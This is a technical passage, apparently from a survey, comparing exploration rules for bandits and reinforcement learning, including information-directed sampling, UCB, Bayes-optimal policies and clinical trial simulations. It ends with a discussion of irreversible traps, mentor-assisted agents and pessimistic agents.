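The knowledge gradient also looks one observation ahead, but it never tosses the new coin with a uniform prior when the known coin lands heads 70% of the time. IDS sometimes does, because either result would be informative. A head would raise the probability that the new coin is better from 30% to 51%, and a tail would lower it to 9%. The expected regret is 0.045 for the known coin and 0.245 for the new one, so IDS minimises its ratio by tossing the new coin with probability 22.5%.

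In the running example, where the untested action gives 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the expected regret is $0.5p$ for the known action and $0.5(1-p)$ for the untested one. If $p$ is below 1/3, IDS tries the untested action in each round with probability

$$\frac{p}{1-2p}.$$

If $p$ is at least 1/3, it tries the action at once.

With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 rounds left, the exact Bayesian tries the action immediately, while the IDS agent takes 98 rounds on average to try it, losing reward in the meantime if the action is good. With $p = 0.0005$, the exact Bayesian never tries the action, but the IDS agent has about a 39% chance of trying it during the run, possibly in the last round, when the result can no longer guide a later choice. UCB1 can also explore in the last round.

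The random choice keeps the IDS agent from settling permanently on the known action. Russo and Van Roy point out that if a deterministic rule based only on the posterior selects an uninformative action once, it will select that action forever.

*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) extends information-directed sampling (IDS) to discounted rewards, with a modified measure of information and an adjustable parameter. The paper compares this extension with the exact optimal policy in bandits with only two possible states. When one coin is known to be fair, the regret of IDS grows logarithmically, as the classical lower bounds require.

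### What IDS guarantees

The ratio leads directly to a bound on Bayesian regret. In round $t$, the expected regret is $\sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the total is at most the square root of $\sum \Psi_t$ times $\sum g_t$. The agent can't gain more information about the best action than the entropy $H$ it starts with. If the information ratio never exceeds $\lambda$, then

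$$BR_Q(n) \le \sqrt{\lambda H n}.$$

Russo and Van Roy show that when rewards stay within a range of 1, $\lambda$ is at most $K/2$ for $K$ actions and at most $d/2$ for a linear bandit with $d$ weights. With 1,000 actions, each equally likely to be best, and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 5,900 in general but about 590 if the rewards depend linearly on 10 weights.

Thompson sampling has the same regret bounds as information-directed sampling (IDS). Russo and Van Roy derive the bounds for IDS by bounding Thompson sampling's information ratio, since the ratio under IDS can't be higher. The evidence that IDS can be much better therefore comes from particular problems.

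In one example, exactly one of 1,024 features matters, and each action tests a set of features. The reward is 1 divided by the size of the set if the set includes the right feature, and 0 otherwise, so every set has the same expected reward in the first round, 1/1,024. Information-directed sampling (IDS) tests half of the remaining features each time and finds the right one in 10 rounds. Optimism and Thompson sampling test one feature at a time, because only a single-feature action can be the best, and may need about 1,000 rounds. Their information ratio (squared expected regret divided by information gained about the best action) is about 129 in the first round, against 1.44 for IDS.

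*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) extends this trade-off between information and reward to environments where actions have delayed consequences, and gives a regret bound that applies to any agent.

### Information-directed sampling without a prior

The original IDS needs a prior, and its regret bound is an average over that prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for linear bandits that avoids both. The agent estimates the weights from its data and uses confidence bounds to estimate each action's regret. For every action other than its current favourite, it finds the weights closest to its estimate under which that action would be at least as good as the favourite. An action is informative if its reward under these alternative weights differs a lot from its reward under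 the estimate, and the closest alternatives count most.

In the three-action example with $a = 2$, the closest alternative is about $(1, 0.5)$. Under that alternative, $x_2$ would give 0.5 instead of 0, while $x_3$ would give 1 instead of 0.999. The squared differences are 0.25 and 0.000001, so by this agent's measure $x_2$ is far more informative, and 250 times as informative per unit of regret. Once the data exclude all the alternatives with enough confidence for the current round, the agent plays the action it estimates to be best.

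Kirschner and colleagues prove that the regret of this algorithm has the best possible leading term, $2a^2 \ln n$ in the example, and that its worst-case regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{n} \ln n$, the same bound as for the standard optimistic algorithm. The proof of the worst-case bound still needs some optimism, in the form of a bonus for actions with uncertain rewards. The result on the leading term assumes a single best action. The remaining terms can grow exponentially as the smallest gap shrinks, so the leading term may describe the regret only after a very long run.

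### When the difference is small

If actions are unrelated, the only way to learn about an action is to play it, so an optimistic algorithm cannot skip a more informative alternative. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that in this case their lower bound reduces to Lai and Robbins's, which suitably tuned UCB algorithms attain.

In short runs, skipping $x_2$ can even be the better choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an optimist that has dropped $x_2$ loses at most 0.001 per round by playing $x_3$. The asymptotically best policy makes an extra $6 \ln n$ trials of $x_2$ and loses 1 on each, which is more than those trials can save unless the run is longer than about 67,000 rounds. An agent that calculated the exact value of information would account for the length of the run, but a rule designed for the limit of very long runs doesn't.

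Worst-case bounds don't show the difference either. The optimist loses at most $\varepsilon n$ by playing $x_3$, and at most about $(1.5/\varepsilon) \ln n$ before it stops playing it. Over a million rounds, the smaller of these bounds is at most about 4,600 for any $\varepsilon$. That is far more than the $8 \ln n \approx 111$ that the best policy would lose here. But every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000, in some environment, so the optimist's worst-case guarantee is close to the best possible.

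This changes when there are more features than rounds and only a few of them matter. Hao, Lattimore and Deng (2021), in *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits*, construct a problem with $d$ features, of which $s$ matter. A small set of actions is very informative about the weights, but each of them loses a lot of reward. An optimist soon rules these actions out and stops playing them. Over $n$ rounds, its regret is at least

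$$\frac{n}{s \ln n \, \ln(ed/s)},$$

which is nearly proportional to $n$. An agent that deliberately plays the informative actions first and then commits to the action that looks best has a regret of order $n^{2/3}$. Optimism therefore fails by the worst-case standard as well.

Hao and colleagues prove that IDS does nearly as well as possible both in this setting and when data are plentiful, but only on average over a prior. Schwartz, Flynn and Neu (2025), in *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling*, obtain such a guarantee for every environment in the class, by building on *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024). They keep the information ratio but replace the ordinary posterior with an *optimistic posterior*. This multiplies an environment's weight by

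$$\exp\left(\lambda_t \times \text{regret the agent's past actions would have had there}\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is small and shrinks over time. It also gives the data less influence than Bayes' rule would. With $\lambda_t = 0.02$, for example, an environment where the agent would have missed 50 units of reward gets 2.7 times its usual weight. The agent thus pays more attention to environments in which it has been missing a lot, which protects it against a prior that makes them look unlikely.

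Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{sdT}$ or $(sT)^{2/3}$, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithms. With $d = 100$ features, of which $s = 10$ matter, the second bound is smaller up to about 100,000 rounds. The algorithm must know $s$, and the second bound also requires that the best action use at most $s$ features. Computing the information ratio exactly is usually too difficult, so Schwartz and colleagues approximate it with samples, but their theorem does not cover the approximation.

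## How do the rules compare when they are run?

Regret bounds are too loose to show which rule will lose less over a few hundred rounds, but for two arms with yes-or-no rewards, a computer can calculate this exactly.

### Two coins, computed exactly

Jacko compared 17 rules with a program that works backwards from the last round through every possible record of successes and failures, weighting each by its probability. Because the program doesn't simulate runs, the results have no sampling error. The Bayesian rules start from the same prior for both arms, with a mean of 1/2, and the Bayes-optimal policy is given the length of the run in advance. The table gives the expected regret after 1,200 rounds for some of the rules.

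| Rule | Rates 10%, 30% | 30%, 50% | 50%, 70% | 70%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 4.16 | 4.92 | 4.65 | 2.54 |
| UCB1 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| UCB1 with 0.18 in place of 2 | 4.95 | 5.85 | 7.45 | 6.04 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2.89 | 11.1 | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| Highest posterior mean | 6.98 | 36.2 | 54.4 | 74.3 |
| Equal split | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

UCB1 loses between 6 and 11 times as much as the Bayes-optimal policy, but only about twice as much in a run of 60 rounds. Its regret hardly changes from column to column because it depends on the gap between the arms, which is always 0.2. Jacko's exact figure of 26.5 for 1,020 rounds agrees with the earlier rough calculation for the 30% and 50% coins, in which UCB1 lost about 26 heads in 1,000 tosses.

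The Bayes-optimal policy loses only 4.8 heads in that run, although Lai and Robbins's formula for very long runs gives a minimum of about 17 for 1,000 tosses. For the 70% and 90% coins, the Bayes-optimal regret falls slightly as the run gets longer, from 2.64 over 660 rounds to 2.54 over 1,200. Checking the other coin early is worth more in a longer run, and the extra checking apparently prevents more regret than the additional rounds add.

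The Bayes-optimal policy is optimal on average under the prior, but other rules can do better at particular rates. With rates of 10% and 30%, the knowledge gradient has lower regret in runs of 180 to 1,200 rounds, and playing the arm with the highest posterior mean does better in runs of up to 180.

The prior explains why the simple rules do well when the true success rates are 10% and 30%. The agent estimates the rate of an untried arm at 1/2, which is far too high. The estimate for any arm it plays soon falls, so it switches to the other one. The prior therefore has the same effect as optimism. With rates of 70% and 90%, the same prior is pessimistic. If the agent starts with the 70% arm and succeeds, that arm's estimate may never fall below 1/2, in which case the agent never tries the better arm. On average, it spends about 31% of the run on the worse arm.

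A short period of forced exploration removes most of this loss. In a run of $n$ rounds, one of Jacko's combined rules plays the arm with fewer failures for the first $\sqrt{4n}$ rounds (about 69 when $n$ is 1,200) and then plays the arm with the highest posterior mean. With rates of 70% and 90%, its regret is 3.7 instead of 74.3.

For two arms, the exact policy is also easier to compute than many researchers assume. Jacko's program takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer for 1,000 rounds and a few days for 4,000.

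### How much depends on the size of the bonus

Most of UCB1's disadvantage comes from the size of its bonus, not from optimism itself. Replacing the constant 2 in the formula with 0.18 reduces its regret to between 1.2 and 2.4 times the Bayes-optimal regret. The change also raises the accepted risk of underestimating an arm at round 1,000 from one in a trillion to about 8%.

Jacko chose the smaller constant, 0.18, because it worked best in numerical experiments, but the regret bounds he cites hold only for constants above 1. A designer who uses 0.18 therefore gives up the guarantee that made UCB1 attractive.

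"Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling", which introduced information-directed sampling (IDS), reports a benchmark with more arms that also shows how much the bonus matters. The first problem has ten coins with success rates drawn from a uniform prior, the second has ten arms with Gaussian rewards, and the third is a linear bandit with 30 actions and five unknown weights. The first two problems last 1,000 rounds each. The table gives the average regret over 2,000 runs, except for the lookahead rule on the linear problem, which is averaged over 500.

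| Rule | Ten coins | Ten Gaussian arms | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS, variance-based version | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| UCB with the bonus from theory | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| UCB with a smaller bonus | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Knowledge gradient, several trials ahead | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

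Bayes-UCB is an optimistic rule that uses a prior. In round $t$ it scores each arm at the level that the arm's mean exceeds with posterior probability $1/t$. On the coins it loses about a sixth as much as UCB1, although both rules are optimistic.

With a smaller bonus, UCB also matches or slightly beats IDS on the second and third problems. That comparison favors UCB, because the experimenters tried many constants on the same problems and kept the best one. The whole benchmark favors the rules that use a prior, because the experimenters drew the true rewards from that same prior, which a designer rarely knows exactly.

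Regret also varies widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On the coins, the knowledge gradient's regret is below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and above 159 in the worst tenth, probably because it sometimes doesn't try the best arm often enough to recognise it. IDS has a milder form of this problem. On the Gaussian arms, its average regret is lower than that of Bayes-UCB, but its regret exceeds 158 in one run in twenty, compared with 117 for Bayes-UCB. An operator who worries about rare bad runs might prefer Bayes-UCB.

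With ten coins, IDS needs about 0.011 seconds to compute each decision and UCB1 about 0.000008, so IDS takes roughly 1,400 times as long. This makes no difference in a clinical trial, but it could in a web service that makes thousands of decisions a second.

### Knowing when the run ends

A comparison can be misleading when only some of the rules are given the length of the run. In simulations, Lattimore compared the finite-horizon Gittins index, using a flat prior, with UCB, Thompson sampling and his own optimally confident UCB. The problems had 2, 5 or 10 Gaussian arms and 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. One arm was best, and the others were all worse by the same amount, which Lattimore varied.

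The Gittins strategy had much lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but in most cases it was only modestly better than optimally confident UCB. Lattimore points out that the two leading rules both use the length of the run to explore less as the end approaches. Some of the Gittins strategy's advantage over ordinary UCB therefore comes from this information, which an optimistic rule can also use.

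Lattimore also computed the exact Bayes-optimal policy for two arms and 2,000 rounds, and it behaved almost exactly like the Gittins strategy. Optimally confident UCB had lower regret than either at its worst gap but did worse in the long term, so each rule did best by the standard it was designed for.

Even the index is slow to compute. Lattimore's table of indices took about 17 hours on eight processor cores, and he considers about 10,000 rounds the practical limit. For longer runs he tested a formula that approximates the index. The approximation still beat UCB and Thompson sampling but did slightly worse than optimally confident UCB.

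### A chain of five states

Exact comparisons are much harder in an MDP, so there is less evidence for that setting. Kolter and Ng tested BEB, whose bonus falls as $1/n$, against a PAC-MDP algorithm whose bonus falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They used a chain of five states in which each action had the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. The agents planned 6 steps ahead, and the results were averages over 500 runs of 5,000 steps.

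BEB earned more, as its theory suggests, because it explores less. Kolter and Ng first tried a wide range of bonus constants and picked the best for each algorithm, which was 2.5 for both, whereas BEB's theorem requires 72. BEB can in principle settle on an inferior policy forever, but they did not find this to be a large concern in the chain. They also warn that such a small test is not a rigorous evaluation.

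The experiment also shows how a strong but wrong prior can hurt performance, though a weak prior made little difference. A uniform prior equivalent to 25 imaginary observations of each state-action pair can hurt BEB in two ways, because it gives a poor model of where actions lead and shrinks the bonus that would make the agent test that model.

An agent in the chain can always go back to the first state, so no mistake is permanent. The prior was wrong only about where ordinary moves lead, whereas in Aslanides's grid it was wrong about permanent losses.

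### Patients treated and treatments proved

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 148 patients, a standard treatment that works 30% of the time and a new one that works 50% of the time. They chose that number of patients so that an ordinary randomised trial would have about an 80% chance (its *power*) of showing that the new treatment is better. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated trials.

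| Rule | Power | Patients given the better treatment | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 81% | 50% | 59.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 80% | 69% | 64.9 |
| UCB | 80% | 72% | 66.0 |
| Highest posterior mean | 23% | 78% | 67.8 |
| Gittins index, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 36% | 86% | 70.2 |
| Finite-horizon index | 28% | 88% | 70.7 |

If every patient received the better treatment, the trial would have 74 successes on average. The finite-horizon index falls only 3.3 short of that, which is consistent with Jacko's exact Bayes-optimal shortfalls of 3.1 for 120 rounds and 3.5 for 180. UCB falls 8 short but keeps nearly all the statistical power of equal randomisation.

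The index rules have low statistical power because they soon stop using the treatment that looks worse. Under the finite-horizon index, only about 16 of the 148 patients receive the standard treatment, too few for a reliable comparison. The standard treatment's observed success rate is also biased downward. It averages about 20%, although the true rate is 30%, because the rule rarely returns to the treatment after a chance run of failures.

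Whether the lost power matters depends on who will use the results. Suppose doctors give the new treatment to later patients only if the trial's statistical test supports it. The finite-horizon index produces 4.7 more successes than UCB during the trial, but the test is 52 percentage points less likely to support the new treatment, which lowers the average number of successes per later patient by about 0.1. Counting both trial and later patients, UCB produces more successes than the index if there are more than about 45 later patients, and equal randomisation does so above about 110.

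A Bayesian could reply that the index rule had the wrong horizon. The horizon was 148 patients, so the rule assigned no value to information for anyone treated afterwards. With a longer horizon, it would have tested the standard treatment more. A Bayesian doctor also wouldn't need a significance test to choose the treatment with the higher posterior mean. Both replies are reasonable, but the designer of the index can only account for later patients if they know roughly how many there will be and how doctors will use the results.

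Adding randomness to an index restores most of the statistical power but loses much of the benefit to patients. When Villar and colleagues added random amounts to the Gittins index, power rose from 36% to 79%, while successes fell from 70.2 to 65.5, slightly below UCB. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* finds the same conflict for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. Its Gittins designs gave patients the largest benefit but had considerably less power than equal randomisation. In one trial setting, changing the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.995 made no significant difference to patients.

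A failed treatment may permanently harm a patient, but these models count it as one lost success, and the next patient starts afresh. In 2015, Villar and colleagues wrote that no actual trial had yet used a bandit rule of this kind. By 2019, Jacko reported a growing number of trials with bandit-based designs, mainly in cancer.

### Learned exploration and bonuses for language models

A designer can train an agent on many bandit problems and let it learn how to explore, instead of choosing a rule. If the training problems come from a fixed distribution and the agent learns to maximise total reward, the best policy it could learn is the Bayes-optimal one with that distribution as the prior. Training then replaces calculating that policy directly, which usually takes too much computation.

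*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests an agent of this kind on three-armed bandits. Its training does not explicitly reward exploration, yet it earns more than both Thompson sampling and a rule that usually plays the best-looking arm but sometimes picks one at random. The advantage over Thompson sampling is not surprising, since that method is designed for good long-run results and does not adjust to a short horizon.

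The agent explored only if the same problem recurred often enough for a discovery to be useful later and its memory was long enough to hold what it found. Both conditions fit value-of-information reasoning, but a third result fits less well. When the experimenters gave rewards in later episodes no weight in its training, the agent kept exploring with almost no loss of performance. An agent that explored only to earn those later rewards would have stopped.

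*When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains language models on bandits and reports that they develop a bias towards exploitation. One of its training signals is the regret of each choice, and another uses UCB as a model of good behaviour. UCB works as a teacher because it always makes the same choice from the same history and needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed, whereas a Bayes-optimal teacher's choices would change with the prior.

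In larger systems, optimism has a practical advantage because bonuses take less computation than the more general exploration methods available for large models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a bonus based on past counts to train language models to reason, and traces the method back to R-max and similar algorithms.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) tests optimistic bonuses in training from preferences, where a judge compares a language model's answers. It compares a new bonus with three earlier optimistic methods and with training without a bonus. The tests use two language models and keep the rest of the training procedure the same, so that any difference comes from the bonus. None of the methods used for comparison calculates what an uncertain answer would be worth as information, so the tests do not show how optimism compares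 with the Bayesian rule.

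## What does optimistic exploration cost when mistakes are permanent?

In the bandits and the five-state chain, an agent that makes a bad choice can make a better one next time. Real agents may not be able to. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff collects no more data. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the reward it has lost, and a single optimistic trial can lead to one.

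### The running example with a trap

Suppose the known action still gives 0.5 every round, and the untested action still has probability $p$ of being good, in which case it gives 1 every round. But now, if the untested action is bad, trying it once permanently ends all reward from both actions.

With $n$ rounds left, the agent gets $0.5n$ if it never tries the action and $pn$ on average if it tries at once. Trying therefore increases expected reward only if $p$ exceeds 0.5. This threshold is the same for any horizon, with or without discounting, because a failure lasts as long as a success. Similarly, the agent that fears permanent punishment has no more reason to try when it is more patient.

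The table gives the expected discounted reward for $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| | A failed trial loses one round | A failed trial ends all reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never try the action | 50 | 50 |
| Try it in the first round | 52.0 | 5 |
| Learn the truth without a trial | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The Bayesian tries the action in the original example but declines it in the version with a trap. The optimist tries it in both, and with the trap this loses 45 of the 50 units it could have expected by declining.

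Learning the truth about the action without trying it is worth 2.5 units in both versions. With the trap, however, trying the action is a bet with no value as information, because once the agent finds out that the action is bad, it has no useful choice left to make.

No policy does well in both environments. Suppose the agent takes the known action for $k$ rounds and then tries the other action. Its regret is $0.5k$ if the untried action is good and $0.5(n-k)$ if it is bad. These add up to $0.5n$ for every $k$, so the regret is at least $0.25n$ in one of the two environments, and choosing $k$ at random doesn't help. In the original example, the best policy's worst-case regret was below 0.5 for the whole run.

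In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a similar pair of environments. One action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

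### How regret proofs avoid traps

A proof of low regret has to exclude such pairs of environments. One way is to assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, as UCRL2's bound does by requiring a finite diameter. Another is to return the agent to a starting state after each episode, so that a trap affects at most the rest of that episode.

Another approach is to allow traps but measure loss only from the agent's current situation. Asymptotic optimality does this by comparing the agent's value with the best value it can still achieve. After a failed trial in the example with the trap, both values are 0, so the agent counts as optimal from the second round onwards. An agent that keeps taking the safe option when the other action is in fact good never counts as optimal, because it could still switch.

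A PAC-MDP guarantee has the same weakness if it compares values from the agent's current state. Entering the trap then counts as one bad step, and every later step counts as perfect. Kosoy remarks that algorithms designed for low regret in this lenient sense, over a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can have infinitely many states, and they never restart.

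The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven". If values are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward in every round has a value of 1, the agent's value must not approach 1. The agent may receive maximal rewards infinitely often, but not in nearly every round.

An *event* is anything that may or may not happen over the agent's lifetime. It is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which the same $k$-step plan would cause the event with probability above a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

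If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or, from some time on, it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself, as a person does with even a pen. The theorem holds for every event, so it doesn't depend on how one defines destruction.

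The proof relies on a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to press a button but only ever presses it three times. A second environment could match the true one exactly until the fourth press, then give the maximum reward at every step forever.

1. The second environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
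2. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never presses the button a fourth time.
3. In the second environment, a fourth press would always be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the agent does instead stays below 1 by some fixed amount.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the first step.

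The same argument works for any number of presses, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to plans of any length. If each press destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $N$ presses is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is below 1% after 500 presses.

As a child, one of the three had wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

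The theorem depends on what the agent is guaranteed to achieve, not on how it explores. It covers Thompson sampling, whose asymptotic optimality looked like an advantage over AIXI in environments that can change. Thompson sampling satisfies a weaker, averaged form of the definition, and the conclusion for it is slightly weaker. The theorem also covers BayesExp and Inq, which explore when they expect to learn a lot. Both try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

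Optimistic agents are known to be asymptotically optimal only in narrower classes of environments, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to R-max or UCRL2, but the argument describes their behaviour well. The imaginary state in R-max, where every action gives the maximum reward for ever, is the second environment in the proof, and the agent plans as if that state were real.

Even UCB1's slow exploration makes destruction nearly certain over enough rounds. Suppose each toss of the worse coin in the earlier comparison had a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Based on the earlier estimates of how often UCB1 tosses that coin, the agent would have about a 27% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, a 4% chance of surviving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving a million.

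The theorem does not specify when the agent will be ruined. An agent that explores very rarely may do useful work for a long time first, so the result is more an objection to asymptotic optimality as a guarantee than a forecast for a particular machine. Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when there are some. The objection is strong because asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than low regret, is also enough to ruin the agent.

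### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stay out

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. AIXI may permanently stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the consequences of continuing to explore.

Suppose an agent gets 0.5 per round and has a button it has never pressed. It believes that pressing the button would bring the maximum reward of 1 per round forever with probability 0.001, end all reward with probability 0.01, and otherwise change nothing. Pressing then adds $0.001 \times 0.5$ to its expected reward per round and subtracts $0.01 \times 0.5$. A Bayesian agent therefore won't press the button unless other evidence changes these probabilities. An optimistic agent presses it because it considers only the best of the three possibilities.

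How well the Bayesian's caution works depends on how accurate those probabilities are. Suppose 100 agents face the running example with $\gamma = 0.99$, and each believes that its untested action is good with probability 0.6, but only 5 of the 100 actions are good. All 100 agents try their action. If a failure loses one round, they collect about 5,200 units between them, more than the 5,000 they would have got by never trying. With the trap, they collect 500, because the 95 agents that find out their prior was wrong can no longer use that information.

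An agent can also make the opposite error and wrongly fear a trap for ever, as under the dogmatic prior. A forum post, *Musings on Exploration*, argues that this should rarely matter in practice, because an agent that understands its world can usually find evidence about a suspected trap elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests in uninhabited places provide evidence of what launching a whole arsenal would do. A trap with no evidence elsewhere would require a law of nature that applied only to one action, and a prior that favours simple laws gives such a law little weight.

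In a comment on the post, Kosoy objected that some dangers can't be studied safely, because the only experiments that could settle the question may risk causing the disaster.

### What counts as a trap

Kosoy's comment also makes the more basic point that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these are real chances in one known environment, A is the best action, and an agent that takes it has no regret even if it ends up in hell. If the outcomes are fixed in advance and the agent doesn't know them, the same probabilities describe a mixture of environments. A is a fatal mistake in some of them, and no agent can avoid large regret in all of them.

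A Bayes-optimal agent behaves the same way under both descriptions because it uses only the averaged probabilities, but an optimist's behavior depends on which description the designer chooses. In the running example with the trap and $p = 0.05$, an optimist that treats the 5% as a chance within a single known environment calculates that a trial is worth 5 and the known action 50, so it stays with the known action. If it treats the good and bad outcomes as two possible environments, it assumes the good one and tries the unknown action, risking the trap.

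The division isn't always obvious. Physicists treat quantum events as random, but if a deeper theory could predict them, a gamble that looks optimal now would look like a fatal mistake to someone who knew that theory. Kosoy concludes that a realistic aim is an agent that acts optimally given its designers' own beliefs, not one that will almost certainly cope with every trap.

### Asking someone who knows

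If someone else knows where the traps are, the agent may be able to get the information worth 2.5 units in the running example without trying the action itself. Suppose an advisor never takes the untested action if it is a trap, and otherwise takes it 10% of the time. The agent lets the advisor choose for up to 20 rounds. If the advisor takes the action, the agent knows it is good and sticks to it. If the advisor hasn't taken it after 20 rounds, the probability that it is good has fallen from 5% to 0.6%, and the agent returns permanently to the known action. This plan is worth about 52.1, compared with 50 for never trying the action and 52.5 for knowing from the start whether it is a trap.

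Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning applies this idea to a finite list of possible MDPs. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$ in every state, but may otherwise behave badly. The agent plans by Thompson sampling. It takes a planned action if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, since the action is then safe. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose. The agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, because otherwise it would have to keep asking the advisor about remote dangers.

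The regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of rounds in which the agent asks the advisor is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 10,000 times longer, regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and requests by a factor of 10. The agent therefore ends up close to optimal, even though the advisor may be mediocre.

But the bound only helps an agent with a very long horizon. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ordinary mistakes that lose about one round's reward, the bound is no better than the trivial limit until the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ reaches about 64 million, even if the bound's unspecified constant is only 1.

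Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent for general environments. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over what its mentor might do. The more it expects to learn about either from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

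Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step for ever. Dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each step were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee, since it was the only learner with access to the mentor.

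Mentee gives up any guarantee of finding the best policy and is guaranteed only to match its mentor. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it acts on its own, it may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself.

Plaut and colleagues deal with that danger by making the agent ask a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar. They assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly right in similar states. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen its intended action in a similar state. They measure regret against the mentor's run from the same starting point, so an agent in hell gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. Even with infinitely many states and no resets, both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

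They go to zero slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a state, total regret and total requests over $T$ steps are both of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

up to logarithms. Over a million steps, this is about 32,000 for $n = 1$ and 530,000 for $n = 10$. With ten numbers per state, the agent may have to ask on half of all steps. It must also be able to measure exactly how far a new state is from the ones it knows, and Plaut and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

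### Planning for the worst case

A designer can also reverse the optimist's rule. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that ranks environments by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across this set. They took the idea from an optimistic agent that chooses the policy with the highest best-case result.

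In the running example with the trap, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ tries the action only if $p$ exceeds 0.95. At $p = 0.6$, the Bayesian tries it and expects 60 units, while the pessimist keeps its 50. Protection against a trap may be worth those 10 units, particularly if $p$ is a rough guess. But the pessimist's threshold is also 0.95 in the original example, where a failure loses only half a unit and the Bayesian's threshold is about 0.01. A pessimist hardly explores on its own, so this agent has a mentor too. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor's policy seems able to earn much more than the agent's own plan. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

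The main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before and isn't too hard to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes its first occurrence goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses an environment that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent's set always includes the no-reward environment. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case result of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor decide. The destruction theorem's proof uses the same construction, except that the untried step leads to heaven instead of hell.

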